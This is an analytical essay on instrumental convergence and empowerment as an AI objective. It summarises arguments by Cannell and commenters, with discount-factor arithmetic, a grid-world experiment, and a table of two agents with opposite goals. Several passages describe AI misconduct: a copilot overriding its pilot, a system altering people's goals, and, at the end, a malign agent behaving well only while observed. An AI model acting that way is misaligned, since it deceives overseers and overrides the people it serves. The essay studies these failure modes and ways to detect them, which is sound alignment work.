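Cannell argues that a sufficiently patient agent will make nearly the same plan whether it plans for power or for its real goal, but accepts that this fails for some goals, such as ending its own existence.

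The formula is plausible for the start of a plan but not for all of it. Suppose two agents spend their first 100 steps gathering resources and then use them differently. Those 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight when the discount factor γ is 0.99, but only about 1% when it is 0.9999. A longer horizon may lengthen the initial period in which different agents act alike, but as γ approaches 1, most of the weight falls on the later period, when they use their resources.

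### Giving people power

Cannell draws a hopeful conclusion from this claim. If power serves almost any long-term goal, a safe AI system only needs to maximise people's power instead of its own, and can do so without a detailed model of human values.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a small grid world. An assistant that knew nothing about another agent's goal tried to increase the number of states that agent could reach. The assistant opened a door for the other agent and, when it planned far enough ahead, moved out of the way to let the other agent reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter planning horizon, the assistant blocked the tunnel, because the other agent would have had fewer immediate options inside it.

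The main objection is that people want power in order to use it. Charlie Steiner pointed out that an AI system that only wanted a person to be powerful would oppose their using that power, since they might use it up. The system would achieve its goal better by persuading the person, or altering them, to want power for its own sake. Everyone's final goals would then be "rinsed away by a convergent instrumental goal".

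Suppose you have $1 million that earns 3% a year, and you expect to live for 40 years. You could spend about $43,000 every year and finish with nothing. A system that measured your options by your bank balance would rate you highest if you spent nothing and died with $3.3 million.

Another commenter cited an experiment in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft in the air has more options than one on the ground. Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that landing would give the pilot more power if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years to live after landing.

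That answers the spacecraft case, since landing safely keeps later options open, but not the money case. Cannell accepts that maximising power neglects short-term enjoyment, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, and suggests using learned human values for the short term. Cannell also suggests matching the system's discount rate to the person's, but this wouldn't help by itself. A steeper discount rate makes early power count for more than late power, so the system might prefer you to have cash now instead of a larger pension. But spending the cash on a meal reduces your balance from then on, so no discount rate makes the meal worth buying.

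Cannell also argues that the human values furthest from a desire for power are the most likely to change in the long run, so locking them in could be disastrous. A commenter replied that these values determine what people would do with the power, including whether the distant future is worth having. An AI system that preserved everyone's power but not their reasons for wanting it would repeat the mistake in Yudkowsky's example, but on our behalf.

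### Two agents that part ways at the end

Carl's objection to Roko involves two agents, one that wants to produce as much happiness as possible and another that wants to produce as much suffering as possible. Suppose each faces the earlier choice between gathering and producing before a fixed deadline, with resources that grow by 10% per step. Both should gather until 11 steps remain and then produce, so they would act alike until they start producing.

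| Steps until the deadline | Steps in which they act alike | Total happiness or suffering produced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 9 | 26 |
| 100 | 89 | 53,000 |
| 1,000 | 989 | 10^42 |

With 100 steps, an observer could watch both agents for 89 steps and see no difference in their behaviour. A longer horizon makes the agents harder to tell apart and makes the eventual difference between them larger.

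Cannell accepts that a system that wants power for people and one that wants it for itself would both begin by making themselves more capable, and that when they diverged would depend on their discount rates. Cannell therefore recommends examining how a system works internally and running it in simulated worlds where the two kinds might diverge sooner.

The table suggests that a shorter horizon could reveal the difference between the agents sooner. With only ten steps, both produce from the start, which shows what each one wants. But this works only if their goals end at step 10. If they care about what happens after the test, both would keep gathering resources, and the one that wants suffering would have a reason to produce a little happiness while anyone was watching.
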